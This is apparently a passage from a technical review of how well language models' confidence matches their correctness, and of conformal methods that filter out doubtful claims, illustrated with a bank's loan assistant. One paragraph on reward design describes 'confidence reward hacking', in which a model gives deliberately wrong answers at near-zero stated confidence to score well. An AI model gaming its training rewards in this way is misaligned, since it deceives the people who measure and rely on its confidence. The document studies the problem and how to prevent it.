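Poor semantic calibration and low diversity might have a single cause, but a remedy for one can make the other worse. A model that answered "ibuprofen" every time and was always right would have a semantic confidence of 1 and perfect semantic calibration, but no diversity. If it alternated between ibuprofen and paracetamol, its diversity would improve, but its confidence, measured by agreement between answers, would be too low.

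The claim is also hard to refute. Hu and colleagues suggest asking, for any failure, what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should produce. Almost any failure can be described in those terms, so the description by itself explains little. It becomes informative once the target distribution comes from an independent source, such as a prompt that specifies how random numbers should be distributed or a record of which loans defaulted.

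Their practical complaint still holds. They found no calibration metrics in the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. Newer models have since replaced these, but a bank that had licensed one of them would have had to measure its calibration itself. To check confidence against correctness, it could start with its tariff and a list of questions. To check the diversity of advice, it would first have to decide how often the assistant should suggest a longer loan and how often refinancing.

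## Experiments on whether confidence matches correctness in free-form answers

Before a bank can measure the calibration of its loan assistant, it has to get a confidence figure out of it. Researchers have four main ways of doing this:

| Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | The model's token probabilities | Almost nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Agreement among samples | Usually only text | Several more answers to each question, and a way to compare their meanings |
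| Verbalised confidence | Only text | A few more tokens, or a second request |
| Separately trained predictor | Past answers marked right or wrong, and often the model's internal states | Training, then a run of the predictor for each answer |

Commercial suppliers often withhold token probabilities and internal states, so a bank that rents a model from them is mostly limited to methods that need only text.

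### Sequence probability

The probability of a whole text shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For a reply of T tokens,

s = exp( (1/T) · Σ ln p(tokenₜ | preceding text) )

Twenty tokens at 90% each now score 0.9 instead of 0.12. This removes the effect of length but not of wording.

The score works best when the output is a short label. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 small open models on sorting users' requests into categories, using nine datasets, including one from retail banking. They measured calibration only on a set of voice-assistant requests, where most labels have one or two words. On the other datasets, the models more often wrote answers that weren't on the list of labels, which made the probabilities harder to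 interpret.

Post-training can distort token probabilities too. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones, rising to 0.22 when the tuned models received the questions in the usual chat format. Ganesh and colleagues found no such consistent effect, so post-training doesn't always worsen calibration.

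Models that reason in writing pose a further problem, because they usually settle on an answer during the reasoning and then give its tokens probabilities near 1 when they state it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 0.36 for the answer tokens of a reasoning model that was right 63% of the time.

### Agreement among samples

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. If pₖ is the share of group k,

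H = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ

In *HalluScan* (2026), pₖ is the number of answers in the group divided by the number of samples, so computing it requires only the text of the answers. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) also uses the probability of each sampled answer.

Take the ten answers about the repayment fee, of which seven gave 1%, two gave no fee and one gave 2%:

H = −(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.80

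The entropy would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the three dissenting answers had each named a different fee, the entropy would be 0.94, but the semantic confidence would still be 0.7. Entropy therefore reflects the whole spread of answers, but it isn't a probability. We can't tell whether an entropy of 0.80 is too high or too low without knowing how often answers with that entropy are right.

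A smaller language model usually groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. This rule is a strict collapsing function. "The fee is 1% and lapses in the last year" implies "The fee is 1%", but not the other way round, so the two answers go into different groups even if the customer's loan has ten years to run, so the lapse doesn't affect them yet. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a common shortcut, which compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group.

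Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. An assistant that had learned an outdated fee might repeat it in all ten samples, giving an entropy of zero. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and sampled three more answers to each. All three repeated the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. The models' stated confidence did much better, at 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and three samples allow only four levels of agreement. But *BEACON* (2026) also found semantic entropy weak on its benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.60. Combining it with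 30 other features raised this to 0.82.

These results don't contradict the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues and Müller and colleagues found for agreement between samples. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whereas confidence can be well calibrated at every level even if most answers fall into one or two levels.

### Asking the model

When only the model's text is available, the method that takes the least compute is to ask the model how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

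Larger models do better but still tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis and tested 11 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as school science. People show the same pattern. One would expect it if stated confidence responds only weakly to difficulty.

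In one of the six sets, the model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so calibration can be measured without waiting for outcomes or grouping similar cases. The models stated an average probability of 34% of being within one year, but the true figure was under 10%. Models that reason before answering had an average calibration error of 0.04 on this set, compared with 0.15 for the others.

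*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and found large differences in their Brier scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite answering only 70.5% of questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. The volunteer largely made up for this lower accuracy by better matching confidence to whether each answer was right.

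Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on work closer to a bank's. In a quiz on reading charts, three models compared as follows:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated the same confidence, but Gemini made five times as many errors. GPT-5.6-sol's apparent calibration may also depend on the quiz being easy. When it had to find answers in a folder of invented financial documents, it answered 83% of questions correctly if the folder held only the relevant documents and 79% if it held all the documents. Sánchez scored the document test with a program that looked for the expected answer in the model's text. A later audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on that program.

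A model's stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence with two differently worded but equivalent prompts. The change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted the same answer into either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. The stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. The experimenters supplied these answers, including many that the model would not have chosen, so the effect on a model's real answers may differ. As a simple remedy, they suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, then asking for a percentage. A bank that validates an assistant this way must keep the prompt fixed, as it would any other part of the model.

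### Predictors trained on past answers

Instead of relying on the model's own figure, one can train a second model to predict whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues compared this with other methods. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Then they measured confidence on similar questions and on six other question sets, without further training:

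| Source of confidence | Calibration error, same kind of question | AUROC | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model, trained only to be correct | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Simple predictor reading internal states | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second language model as predictor | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
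| Stated by the model, trained to be correct and calibrated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Both predictors were well calibrated on familiar questions but much less so on new ones. The second language model also roughly doubles the cost of running the system.

In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) built predictors from a small model's internal states and token probabilities, using a larger model's answers as a reference during training. They tested them on computer programs, mathematics and medical questions. Some predictors trained on one field also worked on another, but a predictor trained on the second field did not always work on the first. A bank with a predictor trained on mortgage questions would therefore have to test it again on credit card questions.

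### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

The last row of the table comes from a change to the reward in training. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

- reward for a right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- reward for a wrong answer: −q²

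If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. Accuracy on familiar questions hardly changed (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the usual reward).

Some penalties for miscalibration can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. Suppose the trainer uses the logarithm instead, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly states q = 0.5 can expect 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero, which earns almost 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of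 reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it occurs in training on ordinary question sets. A model that learned to do this would look well calibrated, because its worst answers would carry the lowest confidence.

Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards prevent the problem, and the result connects with the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer at a stated threshold t. Imagine that a model with confidence q sits this exam at every threshold and answers only where t is below q. If each threshold has the weight 2(1 − t), the total is

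right: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong: −∫₀^q 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −q²

Damani and colleagues used exactly these rewards. The more recent *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea to the steps before the answer by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

Even the best method in the table had a calibration error of 0.21 on other question sets. A bank can use this kind of training only if it controls the model's weights or persuades its supplier to do the training.

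### Calibration claim by claim

A single confidence figure for a long reply doesn't show which part is doubtful, so researchers divide the text into claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) requires each claim to state a single fact, be verifiable against evidence, and make sense without the rest of the text. Each claim gets its own confidence, based on agreement between samples or a further request to a model. The confidences are calibrated if, for example, evidence supports about 70% of the claims with a confidence of 0.7.

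For the loan assistant, a reply might break down like this, with invented figures:

| Claim | Confidence | Supported by the tariff? |
|---|---|---|
| Early repayment of this loan costs 1% of the balance | 0.95 | Yes |
| The customer must give 30 days' notice | 0.70 | No |
| The fee on this loan lapses in the last year | 0.60 | Yes |

Pooling claims from many replies gives the validator far more cases than pooling whole replies. But claims in the same reply tend to be right or wrong together. If the assistant has confused two loan products, all three claims in its reply may be wrong, so a thousand claims from 300 replies provide less evidence than a thousand independent cases. This also means the validator can't multiply the claims' confidences to find the chance that the whole reply is right. The method doesn't count omissions, such as a missing warning, because they aren't claims.

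Meyer and colleagues tested whether confidence matched correctness on 100 claims that DeepSeek Flash wrote about 20 people. Average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims it contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, so the study is weak evidence of how well confidence exposes errors. It is stronger evidence that claims are hard to check, because a language model first marked 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers found by hand that 15 of those marks were wrong.

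Developers can also train models to state confidence within long texts. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence in each sentence, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model divide its reasoning into claims and state its confidence in each. Both papers define correctness as factual correctness. *LoVeC* explains that people can judge facts objectively, unlike creativity or coherence.

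### Judging a text by its readers' predictions

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, took a different approach that does not require dividing the text. What matters to a customer, on their view, is whether reading the text leads to sound expectations. A reader sees a text z, then faces a question x and assigns probabilities f(x, z) to the possible answers. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if, at every level β,

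P(the reader's favoured answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β

Suppose the assistant writes that early repayment "probably costs 1%, though some older contracts have no fee". Customers who read this estimate the chance that their contract has the fee. If three quarters of those who estimate 75% do have the fee, the text was calibrated for that group. This holds whether the assistant expressed its doubt as a number, a hedge or a list of alternatives.

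Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for this in two steps:

1. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.
2. A small model played the reader. It read Llama's paragraph and gave probabilities for the answers to a related question, and Llama earned the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

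The logarithm is harmless here, because it rewards belief in the true answer, and a deliberately wrong paragraph would lower that.

On trivia questions, the trained model led both human and simulated readers to better-calibrated predictions than the same model trained only for factual accuracy, and the readers were at least as accurate. Simulated readers also did better on science and biomedical questions. The model kept its advantage when it wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it was not trained on, and the researchers checked individual claims. The biographies were more accurate partly because their claims were vaguer, which made them easier to get right.

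Under this definition, calibration depends on who reads the text. Readers in the experiments were told to ignore what they already knew. A bank's customers get no such instruction, and a nervous first-time buyer and an accountant may read "probably" differently, so the same text can be calibrated for one and not the other.

### Rewriting hedges to match measured confidence

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) edits a model's answers without changing the model. The method can start from any confidence signal, including agreement between samples. If seven of ten answers fall into the largest group, the method represents the confidence as a Beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3. The distribution's mean is 0.7, and its width represents how much readers would differ.

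The mean then needs correcting, because seven in ten may not mean 70% right. Platt scaling does this with a logistic regression on past answers of known correctness:

corrected logit = w · logit(stated) + b

The same regression that gives a default model its calibration slope and intercept is used here to correct miscalibration. With w = 0.8 and b = −0.48, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.55, and the distribution becomes Beta(5.5, 4.5). Temperature scaling keeps b at zero and adjusts only w.

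Next, the method takes a list of hedging phrases, each with a distribution of how confident it sounds, and finds the phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected one. A language model then uses these phrases to rewrite the answer. For example, "The fee is 1%" might become "The fee is more likely than not 1%".

Yeh and colleagues tested this with five open models on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Their rewritten answers were better calibrated than answers from models simply told to hedge. Three small language models judged how confident each text sounded, though the researchers compared these judgments with human ratings. The method needed 20 samples per question. It assigns one confidence level to a whole answer, so in a long reply it would probably have to be applied to each claim separately.

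### Does a correction carry over to new subjects?

A correction is most useful if it works on questions for which nobody has collected right answers. Yeh and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on each of the three question sets and applied it to all three. With agreement between samples as the signal, calibration error in the rewritten answers fell by these average amounts:

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
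|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction helped in every case, and one fitted on a different subject sometimes worked better than one fitted on the subject being tested. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the error. If the models are overconfident on both subjects, a correction that sharply lowers confidence on one also helps on the other.

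The explanation also implies that a correction fitted on one kind of question can fail on another. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, so a correction fitted on the hard questions would lower confidence on the easy ones, where it was already too low. A bank that fitted its correction on disputed contract clauses could therefore make its assistant underconfident about opening hours. The bank would need some checked answers from each kind of question, much as a hospital recalibrates a risk model on its own patients.

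Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models that answer questions about medical images. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, was right on 61% of questions with an average confidence of 94%. Larger models were no better calibrated, and the gap was wider for open-ended questions than for those with fixed options. Changing the prompt brought no consistent improvement. Platt scaling, which uses checked answers to adjust confidence, cut the average calibration error of stated confidence in the mid-sized models from 0.42 to 0.04 on open-ended questions, and from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with fixed options. The researchers fitted and tested it on different questions from the same collections, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on questions from other sources.

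### Calibrated but useless

These large reductions did not change the AUROC. For InternVL3-8B, one of the medical models, stated confidence on questions with fixed options had an AUROC of 0.52 both before and after Platt scaling. A doctor could use this model's corrected confidence to estimate roughly how often it is right overall, but would learn almost nothing about whether its answer on a particular image is correct.

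Band and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that always states its average accuracy. It has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. For example, two loan assistants might each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first states 80% confidence every time. The second states 95% on 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 57.5% on the other 400, of which 230 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If staff have time to check 400 answers, they will catch about 80 of the first assistant's 200 errors, because they can only pick answers at random. With the second assistant, they can check the 400 lower-confidence answers and catch 170 errors.

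A model can also be overconfident and still rank problems usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After the researchers removed unsuitable ones, 87 remained. The model gave these an average chance of 62% and solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.09 that a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored. The request for 100 problems may have pushed the probabilities up, because a model that could find only 20 that qualified would have had to overstate its chances on the rest. The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. The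 AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on related problems, but a mathematician with limited time would still have done well to start with the problems the model rated most likely to be solved.

Poor ranking is the harder of the two faults to repair. Platt scaling can correct probabilities that are too high by fitting two numbers, but improving the ranking requires new information about the individual answer. Byun and colleagues added a score for whether the answer was grounded in the image, which raised the AUROC by 5 points on average and by 7 on open-ended questions. A bank might similarly check whether the fee in a reply appears in the tariff.

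### Experiments that depend on an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers: trivia, exams, mathematics, and biographies checked against Wikipedia. Even with known answers, scoring can be wrong. Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found several that were right, including "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". Correcting the scores and removing one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. Marking right answers wrong makes a model look overconfident, and these scoring errors may account for a larger share of the apparent errors in better models.

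Some of the loan assistant's work fits this pattern, since the tariff determines each fee. But if a customer asks whether to lengthen the loan or refinance it, and the assistant recommends refinancing with 80% confidence, there is no agreed event that should happen in 80% of such cases. The bank could define one, such as approval by an experienced adviser, but it would then be measuring whether the assistant can predict advisers' opinions. It also could not assume that good calibration on fees extends to advice, given how much calibration varied even between subjects that had an answer key.

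## Error guarantees obtained by withholding doubtful claims

The bank could manage without accurate confidence figures if it could reliably remove the assistant's doubtful claims before a customer reads them. It can use conformal prediction to decide how much to remove. This method uses labelled past cases to set a confidence threshold that guarantees a chosen average error rate on new cases of the same kind. A confidence of 0.8 doesn't have to mean an 80% chance of being correct, because the method uses the figures only to rank the claims.

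### Finding the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted the method to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* and called the result conformal factuality. Suppose the bank will accept a false claim in at most 10% of replies and has 99 past questions to work with.

1. The assistant answers each question, and a language model splits each answer into claims.
2. A program scores every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's best score counted how often the claim reappeared in five further answers to the same question.
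3. People mark each claim as true or false against a reference, in this case the bank's tariff.
4. For each answer, the bank finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. The filter deletes every claim at or below the threshold, so this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
5. The bank sorts these 99 values and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold.
6. From then on, a program filters each new answer with this threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a reply.

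The three claims in the earlier reply about early repayment scored 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60. Only the second, on the notice period, was false, so the reply's value is 0.70. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so its value lies below every possible score. If the 90th smallest value is 0.82, filtering at 0.82 removes every false claim from 90 of the labelled answers and leaves at least one in each of the other nine.

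### Why the guarantee holds

With n labelled answers and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 99 answers and 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(every claim left in a new answer is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound requires exchangeability, meaning that the labelled answers and the new one are drawn in the same way, so that their order carries no information. The upper bound also requires that no two answers have the same value. Here the probability is between 90% and 91%.

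The guarantee depends on where the new answer's own lowest safe threshold falls when sorted with the other 99. The bank can't see this threshold because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. Under exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, and the filter removes all the new answer's false claims.

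This argument holds however poor the scores are, even if they are random. With random scores, though, false claims would score as high as true ones, and the threshold would delete most of the text. How much text survives depends on how well the scores rank the claims, so recalibrating the scores would not preserve more of it.

A stricter error target requires more labelled answers. The bank needs at least nine for a 10% error rate and at least 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the only safe threshold deletes every claim.

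The probability is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers, but the bank will label one set and use it for months. With 99 answers, the threshold's true success rate varies around 90% from one labelled set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into halves, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the standard deviation was about nine points, partly because the test halves were small.

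### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. Only about a quarter of the model's short biographies were free of false claims before filtering. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing roughly a quarter of the claims increased the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points. On competition mathematics, removing about a tenth produced a similar gain. Filtering eliminated some answers completely, and in one case it replaced a biography of a Colombian high jumper with a recommendation to use a search engine.

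The loss can be much larger. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtered answers that models had written after searching Wikipedia up to three times. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on the same kind of Google questions:

| Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
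| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

The last row meets its 95% target because the guarantee covers all questions and counts an empty answer as free of error. Of 100 questions, about 83 get no answer, 15 get a fully supported answer, and two get an answer with an unsupported claim. Without the filter, 65 answers would have been fully supported and 35 would not. A bank can describe this as 98% reliability, but a customer who receives an answer has about a one in nine chance of reading something unsupported.

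Across two models and three sets of questions, between 17% and 60% of answers had any text left at the 95% target. These figures are rough because Rehman and Yeh had only 60 questions per set and used 30 at a time to find the threshold. Part of the loss of text may also be due to their score, which measures how similar a claim is to the retrieved passages. A sentence with the wrong fee can be almost as similar to the tariff as one with the right fee.

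With a better score, filtering would keep more claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared large language models as scorers with small models trained to check whether a document supports a statement. On biographies, the small models did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation. At high targets, though, filtering removed most of the true claims whichever scorer was used. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies the threshold during generation instead of cutting claims afterwards. At the same target, this gave more useful answers than filtering, especially where claims depended on one another.

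### A list of candidate answers

A system can also offer several answers instead of shortening one. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample answers from a model until the list very probably contains an acceptable one. They use one threshold to reject samples too similar to an answer already on the list, another to reject samples of low estimated quality, and a third to stop sampling once confidence in the whole list is high enough.

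They choose the thresholds by trying many combinations on labelled questions. For each combination, they start from the assumption that its error rate is above the tolerated rate ε, and accept it only if a binomial test makes that assumption implausible. With 99 questions, a tolerated error rate of 10% and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a combination, a single combination passes if it fails on at most four questions. Testing many combinations requires further safeguards. Conformal factuality, by comparison, accepts a threshold that fails on nine. The stricter rule gives a stronger guarantee:

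P( P(the list contains an acceptable answer | labelled data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the bank can be 95% sure that the thresholds it uses keep the error rate at or below 10%. If no combination passes, the method abstains.

Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia, with up to 20 samples each, and the average error never exceeded the target. The criteria for an acceptable output were fairly mechanical. An X-ray report passed if a program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report, and a summary passed if its wording overlapped enough with one that a person had written.

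Telling a customer that the fee is either 1% or nothing is not very informative. An employee who can check the tariff could pick the right answer from such a list, so the method suits a tool for staff better than a public website. The method also does not help with errors that the model repeats in every sample. For long answers, Quach and colleagues use the same kind of test to identify individual sentences that are likely to be correct.

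### Filtering a chain of reasoning

Deleting claims one by one can leave later steps of an argument unsupported. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of the proof that √2 is irrational, in which "p² is even" is justified only if the earlier step "p² = 2q²" remains. To avoid this problem, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims rely on which others. Their filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim relies on. They count an answer as correct only if each remaining step follows from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it.

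On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered answers met this stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its targets when judged by the same standard. The more coherent answers were also more useful for a second attempt. A GPT model originally made errors on 28% of the problems. Rubin-Toles and colleagues set both filters to a 5% error target, gave the model the filtered answers and asked it to fill in the gaps. Its error rate fell to 10% with the more coherent answers and to 26% with answers filtered claim by claim.

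*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true logical dependencies may not be available in practice. The lower bound still holds with a poor graph if people judge each filtered answer as a whole, but the filter may delete too much. Judging whole answers takes a lot of work, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried having people judge each claim on the assumption that the graph was right. On a second set of reasoning problems, where they had only these labels, the results departed somewhat from the target. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long answers.

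### An average can hide a bad group

If 80% of the bank's customers ask simple questions and receive a false claim 2.5% of the time, while the other 20% ask about discontinued loans and receive one 40% of the time, the average is exactly 10%. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't help the second group.

Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the error rate for one topic or group of users may differ a lot from the target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold depend on features of the prompt, so that the target holds within groups chosen in advance. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also varies the threshold by prompt, but applies it to lists of candidate answers. The bank would need to collect labelled answers about discontinued loans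 as well as common ones, and the error rate would still be an average within each group.

A stricter threshold for difficult questions can leave little of the answer, so Cherian and colleagues also lower the guaranteed probability of correctness for some prompts to keep more of the text. Varying the guarantee is more honest than returning an empty reply, but the customer needs to know which probability applies.

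### When the model or the questions change

Exchangeability can fail even if customers keep asking the same questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, ran eight small models on multiple-choice questions. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, and the precision of the model's stored numbers. Conformal prediction returned a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The sets did so 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same in calibration and use, but when the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%.

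A low temperature pushes the probability of every option except the most likely one towards zero. A correct answer ranked second may then miss a threshold that it would have passed at a higher temperature. The experiment didn't involve free text, but temperature also affects how much sampled answers agree, so a filter based on agreement could have the same problem. As a cautious remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser find a threshold for each combination of settings and use the one that excludes the fewest options. This restores the guarantee for every combination tested but makes the lists longer. A text filter would instead use the threshold that deletes the most claims.

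Chen and colleagues set thresholds with labelled GPT-4 answers and applied them to answers from smaller open models. The share of error-free answers sometimes fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. A bank that switches to another language model will therefore probably need to label new answers. In another test, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and reliability dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought reliability back to the target but left many more answers empty.

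Several methods adapt the guarantee to new questions without starting again. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new prompts, which improved reliability on exam questions. For cases where only the mix of topics has changed, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to. Both methods need labelled cases similar to the new ones, which the bank won't have in the week it launches a new type of loan. The surest remedy is to collect new labels. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee failed on images from a different source and held again after recalibration on 1,000 of them.

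### Who decides what is true

Under the guarantee, a claim is "true" if the people or programs that labelled the answers marked it as true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They also counted subjective statements as true. Under that rule, "refinancing would be a sensible choice" would always count as true, so a bank could meet its 10% target even if its assistant gave bad advice.

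Automatic labels are cheaper, but they are estimates. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to score how well a reference supports each claim and counts the claim as correct if the score passes a fixed cut-off. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, each model checked claims from its own answers, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the answer and the label.

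Mohri and Hashimoto point out that their theorem holds for any standard of support, whether experts or an automated fact checker apply it, but the bank still has to find out how often its labels are wrong. If the labelling process would overlook a false claim in 5% of filtered answers, the real error rate could be as high as 15% under a 10% guarantee. Experts could estimate the gap by rechecking a random sample. They may still disagree about reasoning because, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues note, an arithmetic step that can be assumed in an advanced proof may be the main point of a school exercise.

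### True replies that leave something out

At the threshold of 0.82, the filter would keep only the claim in the assistant's reply that early repayment costs 1% of the balance. It would rightly delete the false claim about the notice period, but it would also delete the true claim that the fee lapses in the last year, which scored 0.60. A customer in the last year of the loan would then expect to pay a fee that no longer applies, even though the remaining claim passed the filter.

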